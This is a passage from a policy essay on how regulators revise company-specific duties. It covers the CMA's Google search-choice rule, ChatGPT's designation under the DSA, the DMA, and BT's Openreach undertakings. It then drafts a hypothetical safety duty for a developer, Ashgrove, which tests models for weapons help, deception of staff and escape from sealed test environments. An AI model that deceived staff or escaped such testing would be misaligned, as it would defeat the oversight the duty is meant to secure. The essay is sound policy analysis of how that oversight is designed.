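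The draft would also let Google decide every six months which of its rivals qualify. OpenAI wants clearer rules and prompt checks by the CMA. For the first six months Google could measure popularity by app downloads, which DuckDuckGo says would favour AI apps that people download for other purposes. The CMA was still analysing responses on 5 November and expected to decide by the end of the year (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

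The CMA took eight months to redraft a duty that has never bound anyone. It has had little chance to revise a duty in force, because its first duty took effect only in September.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, EU legislators adopted the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and wider risks from online services. The Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act.

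Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* how a chatbot came to fit this category. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT gained that ability after its launch and now has 159.1 million search users in the EU. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can search the web or answer from the model alone.

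The Commission could instead have designated ChatGPT a very large online platform, a category meant for social media and marketplaces. That would have brought content moderation duties. But it would also have brought safe harbour, the legal protection for companies that host other people's content, as Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Applying safe harbour to ChatGPT would have implied that the output of OpenAI's own model was someone else's content.

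The search-engine category leaves some of the product in doubt.

| Part of OpenAI's service | Do the DSA's strictest duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Web search, including how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources | Yes |
| Advertising | Yes: OpenAI must assess its risks and publish a record of the adverts |
| Conversation without a web search | Unclear, but it may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess |
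| Design and training of the model | Probably, where they affect the information that search users see |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Almost certainly not |

Stan suggests that the duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the conversation then turns to whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They expect the Commission to settle many of these questions only as it supervises OpenAI.

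From January 2027 the DSA will require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and public security, among others. OpenAI will also have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It faces fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These are useful powers, and the Commission got them without waiting for a new law. But its authority is clearest over the part of ChatGPT that most resembles a search engine, and a model may help someone make a weapon without searching the web. The AI Act covers the model separately.

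### The DMA's closed list

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is harder to extend to new products, because generative AI is not on its list of core platform services. MLex's *Inside the EU's rocky path to regulate AI under its gatekeeper rulebook* reports that the Commission put AI at the centre of its first review of the DMA, due by May 2026, and considered whether existing obligations already covered it. The review left the list unchanged. The Commission can investigate a new kind of service and propose an amendment to add it, but the European Parliament and the member states have to pass the amendment.

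Vermeulen and Lemoine think that designating ChatGPT under the DMA's existing search-engine category no longer looks far-fetched, though the test would be harder to meet. One difficulty is that the DMA requires three years of user figures to presume an entrenched position, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only in October 2024. For now, the Commission would probably have to prove its case through a market investigation, as it is trying to do with cloud services.

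UK law has no such list, so the CMA could in principle investigate AI assistants without new legislation, though it would still have to prove that a company had market power in them. A safety law that designated whole developers would avoid these arguments about product categories.

### Thirteen years of Openreach's undertakings

Telecoms regulators have been revising individual companies' duties for much longer. In 2005 Ofcom was considering asking the Competition Commission to investigate BT, which owned the lines its rivals needed and competed with them for customers. BT offered more than 230 binding commitments, called undertakings, to avoid an investigation, and Ofcom accepted them that September.

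BT moved its local network into a separate division called Openreach. Openreach had to sell its main products to rivals on the same terms and timescales as to the rest of BT, through the same ordering systems. Its managers' bonuses could not depend on how well the rest of BT did. A five-member Equality of Access Board, with three members independent of BT, checked compliance and reported to BT and Ofcom. Rivals constantly placed orders with Openreach, so they could also report poor treatment.

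The undertakings achieved much of what Ofcom wanted. Rivals had installed their own equipment on fewer than half a million BT lines at the end of 2005 and on more than five million by 2009. Falling regulated prices also contributed to this growth.

Ofcom and BT changed the undertakings several times, including in 2009, when BT was planning faster broadband that ran on fibre as far as the street cabinets. The original undertakings largely confined Openreach to the physical lines and left the electronics to other parts of BT, but the new network needed electronics inside the cabinets. Ofcom agreed to let Openreach run that equipment, provided rivals could buy the resulting service on equal terms. The change moved the boundary between Openreach and the rest of BT to suit the technology, but kept the purpose of the duty the same.

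These changes needed BT's agreement because the undertakings were BT's own promises. The CMA can vary a conduct requirement without Google's consent, although it must consult first.

By 2016 Ofcom had concluded that the undertakings were good at preventing BT from giving its retail business better everyday service, but that BT could still favour that business when deciding where and when to build new networks, which was a more important problem. After Ofcom threatened to impose a stronger separation, BT agreed in March 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company whose board would have a majority of independent members. About 31,000 staff moved to the new company in October 2018, and the new commitments replaced the undertakings, though BT still owns Openreach and the network.

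A safety regulator could make the same mistake. Ashgrove, the hypothetical large developer, might pass every inspection of its tests while its board decided to train a much more dangerous model. Routine compliance checks would not reveal that decision, so the regulator would also need to see the company's plans.

### The cost to investment

If a regulator can change a company's duties, the company may hesitate to invest. Suppose a telecoms company could spend £1 billion on a fibre network that would earn £100 million a year, and its investors require at least £80 million. If the company expects the regulator to make it share the network on terms that cut those earnings to £60 million, it won't build. The regulator could promise not to do this, but it would have a strong reason to open the network to rivals once it was built.

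Grajek and Röller (2012) tested for this problem in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*. They studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years, and compared the value of each operator's infrastructure with an index of how strictly its country regulated access to networks. Stricter regulation reduced investment by the former monopolies and by individual new entrants. When the former monopolies invested more, regulators responded by requiring more access, which Grajek and Röller call a commitment problem.

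By contrast, a 2006 study by London Economics and PwC for the European Commission had found more investment in countries with better-rated regulation. A simple comparison can't separate the effect of regulation on investment from the effect of investment on regulation. Grajek and Röller tried to do this, but their method depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to check.

Investment is only one measure of success. In *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015), Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven used local UK data from the Openreach years and found that access for rivals did little to increase the number of people with broadband but improved its quality.

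Grajek and Röller measured how strict access rules were, not how often regulators changed them, so their evidence on revisable duties is indirect. It rests mainly on their finding that regulators responded to investment. In AI safety, the closest parallel is the ratchet effect, which could lead developers to hold back their best safeguards. A safety regulator should also consider which investment it discourages, because less spending on test facilities would be a loss, but delaying a model that nobody knows how to control might be a benefit.

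Some governments have tried to solve the commitment problem through legislation. In 2007 Germany exempted new telecoms markets from regulation in most circumstances, which would have protected Deutsche Telekom's new high-speed network. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the exemption in 2009 because it restricted the discretion that EU law gave the national regulator. Companies can rely fully on a promise not to revise their duties only if officials no longer have the power to revise them.

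### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer a way to decide which parts of a duty should be easy to change. They recommend that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules only where these are already possible. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up their expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

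Principles can be too vague, while detailed rules can become outdated. Schuett and colleagues also note that principles cost more to enforce and that rules can encourage box-ticking. Rather than recommend one approach for the whole field, they apply their framework separately to nine safety practices, including testing models, securing model weights and monitoring misuse. Rules for securing weights could probably come early, since companies already know a lot about protecting valuable computer files.

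The proposal by Schuett and colleagues depends on seven assumptions. They assume that experts understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, that regulators are better at judging what companies do than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. They say that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

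Most of the assumptions still look reasonable in late 2026, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can cope with some legal uncertainty. But the recommendations only work together. A principle without close oversight leaves a company to decide for itself what safety requires, which is largely the position under California's SB 53. Regulators may also never get round to writing the specific rules, so the law should set a deadline for the first ones.

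The CMA's search-choice draft already has a similar structure. Its binding text requires a "reasonable number" of search services on the screen, and the CMA explains in separate notes that this means about 12. Google may depart from the notes if it can show that its approach still meets the duty. The CMA could therefore change the number without rewriting the duty.

### A safety duty for Ashgrove

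Suppose Ashgrove is the only developer that gives each new model to thousands of AI agents working on its own research, months before any customer can use it. The law contains a general principle that developers must not use a model internally until they have tested it for severe dangers. The regulator applies this to Ashgrove with the following duty:

> Before using a newly trained model for anything except testing, Ashgrove must test the finished model in a sealed environment for the dangers listed in the annex. It must send the results to the regulator at least five working days before that use begins.

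The annex covers help with weapons or hacking, as well as attempts by a model to deceive staff or escape from the test environment. Ashgrove can easily follow the duty because it finishes four models a year and each full test takes a week.

Two years later Ashgrove starts to let its models learn from the work they do. The weights now change every night, and no model is ever finished. On one reading, Ashgrove must run a week-long test on each of 365 versions a year, which would stop it from using the model at all. On another, it never has to test anything, because training never ends. The regulator revises the duty:

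> Ashgrove may use a model internally only if it has fully tested a copy of that model, saved within the last 21 days, for the dangers listed in the annex. Each night it must run a short version of the tests. If any score exceeds its level in the last full test by more than the margin in the annex, Ashgrove must return to the last fully tested copy until it has tested the new one. It must send the regulator the results of each full test within two working days.

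Ashgrove can comply by saving a copy of the model every two weeks and testing it for a week while the model keeps working. It has to compare each night's scores with those from the last full test. If the margin were five points and Ashgrove compared each night only with the night before, a score could rise four points a night for 20 nights, or 80 points in all, without triggering anything.

This revision is necessary, but it weakens the duty in two ways. Under the old duty, Ashgrove fully tested every version before using it, whereas now a model can learn for up to three weeks with only the short tests to catch a new danger. That may be acceptable in order to have rules that fit the new method. The regulator also used to get the results five working days before a model started work, and now may get them afterwards. This second change has nothing to do with how the model learns, and the regulator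 could easily have kept the waiting period for a model's first use. An official concentrating on the new training method might not notice this, and Ashgrove would have no reason to point it out.

### Protecting a duty when it changes

The regulator could guard against this by publishing a comparison of the old and new duties and giving a reason for each protection it removes. Here it would have to explain why it dropped the five-day wait. A comparison would also have helped with the search-choice duty, where a single CMA draft widened eligibility and made the yearly reminder easier to ignore.

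It could also test the revision. For three months, Ashgrove could run the full tests every week as well as the short ones every night. If the weekly tests kept finding dangers that the nightly ones had missed, 21 days would be too long.

The law also has to cover the period before the regulator finishes the revision. At the CMA's pace that could take most of a year, and Ashgrove would gain from every week of delay if its duty were unclear in the meantime. A better default would be to bar a model from learning while in use until the new duty is ready. The old duty would then still make sense, because each frozen version would count as a finished model. Ashgrove would also have a strong reason to tell the regulator early about a new training method.

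This default would be harsh if officials were slow, so they would need a deadline too. If they missed it, Ashgrove could use its own proposed tests for a limited time, provided an independent evaluator had approved them.

Some parts of the duty need to be more predictable than others. Ashgrove might spend $200 million on a sealed test facility, so it should know that the basic requirement to test there will last for, say, five years. It needs much less certainty about the tests themselves. If researchers discover a new way to make a model reveal dangerous knowledge, the regulator should be able to add that method to the annex within days.

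The company will usually be the first to ask for a revision, because it knows when a duty has become expensive or awkward. It is much less likely to report that a duty has become too easy to meet. The regulator should therefore schedule its own reviews, perhaps every six months, and at each one ask outside testers what the current duty would miss.
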